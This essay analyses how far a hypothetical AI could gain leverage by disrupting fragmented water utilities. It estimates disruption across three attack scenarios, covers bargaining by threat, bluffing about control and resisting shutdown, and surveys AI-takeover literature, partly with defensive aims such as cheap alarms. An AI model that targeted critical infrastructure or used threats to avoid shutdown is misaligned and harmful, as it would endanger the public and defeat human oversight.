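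Counting residents also leaves out the effects on other services. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Sector Resilience Report* (2014) uses assessments of 2,661 important sites, of which 75% depended on an outside water supply. *Water Sector Resilience Final Report and Recommendations*, from NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, draws on the same assessments and reports that sites needing water for their core work could lose at least half of their function within eight hours of losing their supply. Nearly all of a hospital's functions could deteriorate within two hours if it could no longer discharge its wastewater.

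The assessments were voluntary, so these figures may not be typical. Still, a utility serving 5,000 residents could give an AI more leverage than others of its size if it also supplies a regional hospital or a power station. An AI seeking leverage would probably choose such utilities first.

### Can people restore service quickly enough?

The third premise has the best support from recent events. Many utilities switched to manual operation during the July attacks, and SecureWorld reports that CISA assessed that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. According to DHS, the tanks in a distribution system typically hold two to five days' supply, which gives staff time to act, although some districts can't draw on a tank without pumps.

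Service doesn't always return to normal once the pumps are running again. The FBI and EPA warn that a loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. People may then have to keep boiling their water after the pressure is back.

Repairs also take longer when many utilities need help at once. DHS warned in 2014 that utilities might not have enough staff to deal by hand with several computer-related disruptions at the same time. Britain's emergency planning also depends on outside help. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, the government plans for a regional event in which companies bring water by tanker, borrow help from other companies and provide an alternative supply within 24 hours.

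Trucking in emergency water is realistic for one city. If 200,000 people each get 10 litres a day, they need 2,000 cubic metres, or about 67 loads in tankers that carry 30 cubic metres each. Supplying half of everyone on US community water at the same rate would take about 53,000 loads a day. The deliveries would cover only drinking and basic hygiene, not firefighting or most toilets.

Manual fallback is therefore a good reason to expect a small or isolated attack to fail, but it gives much less assurance against an attack that damages equipment or stops many large utilities at once.

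### Three scenarios

The four factors of leverage can be combined in a rough calculation:

L = P × s × e × T

P is the number of people served by the utilities in the scenario. The factor s is the share of those people whose supply depends on equipment the AI can command. The factor e is the share of people within the AI's reach who lose normal service despite storage, local controls and manual operation. T is the average number of days they go without it. The result, L, is measured in person-days without normal service, so 1,000 people who must boil their water for two days count as 2,000.

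Each scenario assumes the AI has already broken into all the equipment within its reach. The first covers all small systems, the second covers the 500 largest systems, and the third covers one hosted SCADA provider with 3,500 customers.

| Scenario | P | s | e | T | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every small system | 54 million | 30–70% | 5–60% | 1–3 days | 0.8–68 million |
| The 500 largest systems | 158 million | 30–90% | 5–50% | 1–14 days | 2.4 million–1 billion |
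| One hosted service | 4–22 million | 5–80% | 5–60% | 1–3 days | 10,000–32 million |

Only the populations in the first two rows come from counts of people served. For the hosted service, the population is 4 million if its customers are the size of an average small system, and 22 million if they are the size of an average community system. The other ranges are assumptions, chosen to be consistent with the evidence on SCADA, storage and past failures. The lowest and highest results are unlikely, because every factor would have to be at its minimum, or every factor at its maximum.

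For small systems, the result depends most on e, which can change it by a factor of 12. Customers may notice nothing if an operator reaches the well before the tower is empty, so inexpensive improvements such as an independent low-level alarm would considerably reduce an AI's leverage.

Repair time matters most for the largest systems, changing the result by a factor of 14. If crews only have to restart the pumps, most people might have normal service again in a day. If the AI floods plants as the power failure did in Richmond, hundreds of cities could need the same electrical parts and technicians. The highest result is 71 million people without normal service for two weeks, which is far more disruption than any attack has caused.

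The result for the hosted service is the most uncertain because it depends most on s, and it isn't clear how many customers have enabled remote control of their main pumps.

The geometric mean of each scenario's lowest and highest results is about 7 million person-days for the small systems, 49 million for the largest and 560,000 for the hosted service. The hosted service has the smallest total, but a single intrusion into the provider might yield all 560,000 person-days, compared with about 165 for each small system and 97,000 for each of the largest. Fragmentation therefore does little to discourage an attacker who can break into the provider.

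### Disruption, bargaining and dependence

Person-days measure how much service an AI could interrupt, but not what it could gain by doing so. It could get leverage from a brief disruption, a lasting threat, or people's dependence on it to run the plant. Fragmentation affects each differently.

**Brief disruption** requires access only at the moment of the attack. An AI might use it to distract officials or slow their response to something else. Fragmentation limits the damage from each intrusion, but AI may make it easier to carry out many intrusions. Attackers already use AI-assisted scripts to find exposed Siemens controllers, according to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*. Low automation helps defenders here because internet scans can't find pumps that aren't connected.

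**Bargaining** is much harder. An AI that wants something in exchange for leaving the water on has to show that it can turn the water off, and keep that ability while people look for it. Suppose it has access to 200 utilities and stops the pumps at five of them to prove it. Federal agencies publish an alert, and 90% of the other 195 disconnect their equipment. The AI can still threaten about 20 utilities, which serve 24,000 people in total if they are average small systems, or more than 6 million if they are among the 500 largest.

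The AI would also need to bargain with someone who could give it what it wants. A town council can pay a ransom, but it can't give an AI more computing power or stop its developer from shutting it down. A company or national government could, but a threat to a few villages might not persuade them. The lack of a central authority over water therefore makes bargaining harder for the AI, even if every small utility would give in.

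Fragmentation can also help the AI, because nobody could quickly inspect almost 50,000 community systems and confirm they were safe. Some utilities don't have a complete list of their networked equipment. An AI could therefore claim to control far more utilities than it does, and officials would have to decide whether to believe it, perhaps while several real failures were under way.

**Dependence** on an AI can develop without any attack or threat. Suppose a river-water plant has ten operators who can run it by hand, enough to keep two on duty at all hours. After the utility installs AI, the number of these operators falls by one each year because more retire than the utility trains. After five years, the remaining five can keep only one on duty at all hours, and after six the utility can no longer cover every shift. The manager still has the authority to switch the AI off, but doing so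 could cut off the water supply.

Small utilities with simple equipment are well protected from dependence on an AI system, because almost any trained operator can run a well pump. A complicated plant that treats river water is more vulnerable. Fragmentation may slow the spread of dependence, since each utility makes its own decision, but it also means that nobody is responsible for tracking how many utilities have become dependent. If several hundred utilities use the same contractor, they could all lose the ability to run their own plants, even though none of them chose to depend on a national system.

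This dependence would often give leverage to the company that supplies the AI. The AI itself would gain leverage only if it could act against that company's wishes as well as the utility's.

### What writers on AI risk say about infrastructure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI seizes it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions that keep people in charge may lose out to those that don't. As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to provide what people want.

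In one of the paper's more extreme scenarios, the economy may no longer maintain the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive if they control only a tiny share of its resources. AI could also outbid people for scarce land, energy and raw materials.

The paper's argument is about whole societies, so applying it to water is an inference. Unlike companies in many industries, neighbouring water utilities rarely compete for the same customers, so a utility can keep its operators without being driven out of business by a neighbour that replaces its own. A utility's customers also pay for the service and, where the utility is public, usually elect the officials responsible for it. These ties would weaken if a data centre became the utility's main source of income, or if residents could no longer afford their bills.

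Another part of the argument applies better to water utilities. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in skills that they think machines will take over. Young workers who expect AI to run treatment plants might not train as operators. That would worsen the existing operator shortage and give utilities another reason to automate, even if the software still needed an experienced person as a backup.

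*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Better AI doesn't guarantee that water utilities will depend on it. Managers at Veolia's French sewage plants often went back to ordinary controls even though the AI was saving electricity. Utilities would become dependent on AI only if they stopped using such alternatives or let them decay.

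The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also supports the view that an AI's gains would be limited. They expect AI to spread slowly in safety-critical work, even if AI methods improve extremely quickly, because organisations need time to test it, change their procedures and satisfy regulators. In an earlier review of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, they found that organisations mostly relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

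Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control without approving every decision, for example through fail-safes that return equipment to a safe state, automatic cut-outs, and limits that give software only the access it needs. They argue that making critical infrastructure harder to attack would protect against both people who misuse AI and AI that acts against its users' intentions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's general account fits what American utilities report, but adoption in water hasn't been slow everywhere. Software controlled most of the Netherlands' water supply by 2012, and K-water extended its AI to 43 plants in about five years. One large organisation can decide faster than hundreds of small ones, so fragmentation may explain part of the slow adoption in the United States, along with the safety concerns that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

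Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, addresses seized control. It says that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and it lists power grids and small government agencies among the places that are poorly defended. Many water utilities are small public agencies, so it is reasonable to include them. Slow adoption thus limits the control that people grant an AI, but it isn't evidence that an AI couldn't take control.

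In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that today's machines don't set a lasting limit on AI. In their view, a superintelligent AI could start with human computers, factories and laboratories, use existing robots to build better robot factories, and continue until it no longer needed anything from people.

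If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, low automation at a water plant would only delay the AI they describe. It could eventually build a robot to turn a hand-operated valve, or ignore the plant. That doesn't defeat the argument that fragmentation and low automation limit an AI that still depends on human equipment, as even their AI would at first. How long the limits last depends on how quickly an AI could build its own physical industry.

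During that time, people would have some leverage over the AI too. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* gives researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI, which would have factories, mines, chip plants and robots that could keep running and expanding without human labour. Until AI reached that point, cutting off a region's water would endanger workers it needed, and it might lose cooling for its own computers. It could still threaten places it didn't depend on, but it would harm itself if it tried to gain power through a general water shortage.

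### Would electricity be a better lever?

An AI might gain more from controlling electricity, because so many separate utilities depend on it. DHS found that water and wastewater treatment plants without backup power cannot operate in a blackout. But about 87% of the water plants it assessed had backup power. Generators typically preserved at least two-thirds of a plant's function for seven days without refuelling.

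The EIS Council's *When Will the Water Come Back On?* gives a more pessimistic account, in which most water systems fail within a few days without electricity. The council campaigns for better preparation for long blackouts. The two accounts may describe different equipment. A treatment plant can have a generator while some of the pumping stations that deliver its water do not. A generator that works for a week is also little help if nobody can bring more fuel.

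The Texas storm of February 2021 is the best test of how far fragmentation protects water from a grid failure. The storm disrupted water service for about half the state's population (Winsor, 2021, *Millions of Texans still scramble for drinking water after devastating winter storm*). More than a week after the grid failed, over 3 million people still lacked clean drinking water (E&E News, *‘Cascading failures’ fueled Texas water disaster*). If all of them went without it for a week, they alone would account for 21 million person-days without clean water, three times the middle estimate for the loss of every small system in the country.

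Burst pipes and trouble getting treatment chemicals were partly to blame, but separate ownership and separate controls provide little protection when utilities share a power supply.

Water systems could still be attractive to an AI. The EIS Council says a water system is harder to restart than an electricity grid, because contaminated water can enter the pipes while the pressure is low. An AI could also cut off a town's water without cutting power to its own computers, though it could disrupt their cooling if they used the same supply. Water and electricity systems also depend on each other, and 82% of the power plants that DHS surveyed needed water. Controlling a utility that supplied one of these plants could give an AI some influence over electricity, even if the utility served few people.
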